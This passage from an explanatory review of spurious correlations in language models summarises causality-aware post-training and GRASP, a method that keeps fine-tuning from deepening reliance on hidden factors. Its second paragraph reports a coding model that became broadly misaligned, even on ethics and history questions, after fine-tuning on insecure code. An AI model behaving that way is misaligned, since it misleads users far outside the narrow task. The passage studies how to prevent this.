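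For language models, much of the evidence concerns reasoning tasks rather than groups of people. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (Gui and Ji, 2025) traces some failures on unfamiliar problems to correlations learned in pretraining. Its method first identifies the events in a problem and then intervenes on them, so that the prediction depends less on familiar associations. Models with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned this way on only 100 examples, outperformed larger ones on two tests of causal and logical reasoning. How a model is fine-tuned can therefore matter more than its size, although these tests do not measure worst-group accuracy.

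Fine-tuning can also create a reliance that the pretrained model did not have. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the example of a coding model that became broadly misaligned, even on questions about ethics or history, after fine-tuning on insecure code. The paper treats this as learning a spurious feature, since the insecure code had other properties besides the coding task. Its method, GRASP, looks for the hidden factor correlated with the task in the fine-tuning data, without using group labels, and then removes the part of each training update that would make the model rely more on that factor. In tests on three datasets, this reduced bias without lowering task performance. Unlike last-layer retraining, which corrects a reliance that training has already produced, GRASP prevents fine-tuning from increasing the model's reliance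 on the factor and leaves the pretrained model's existing use of it unchanged.
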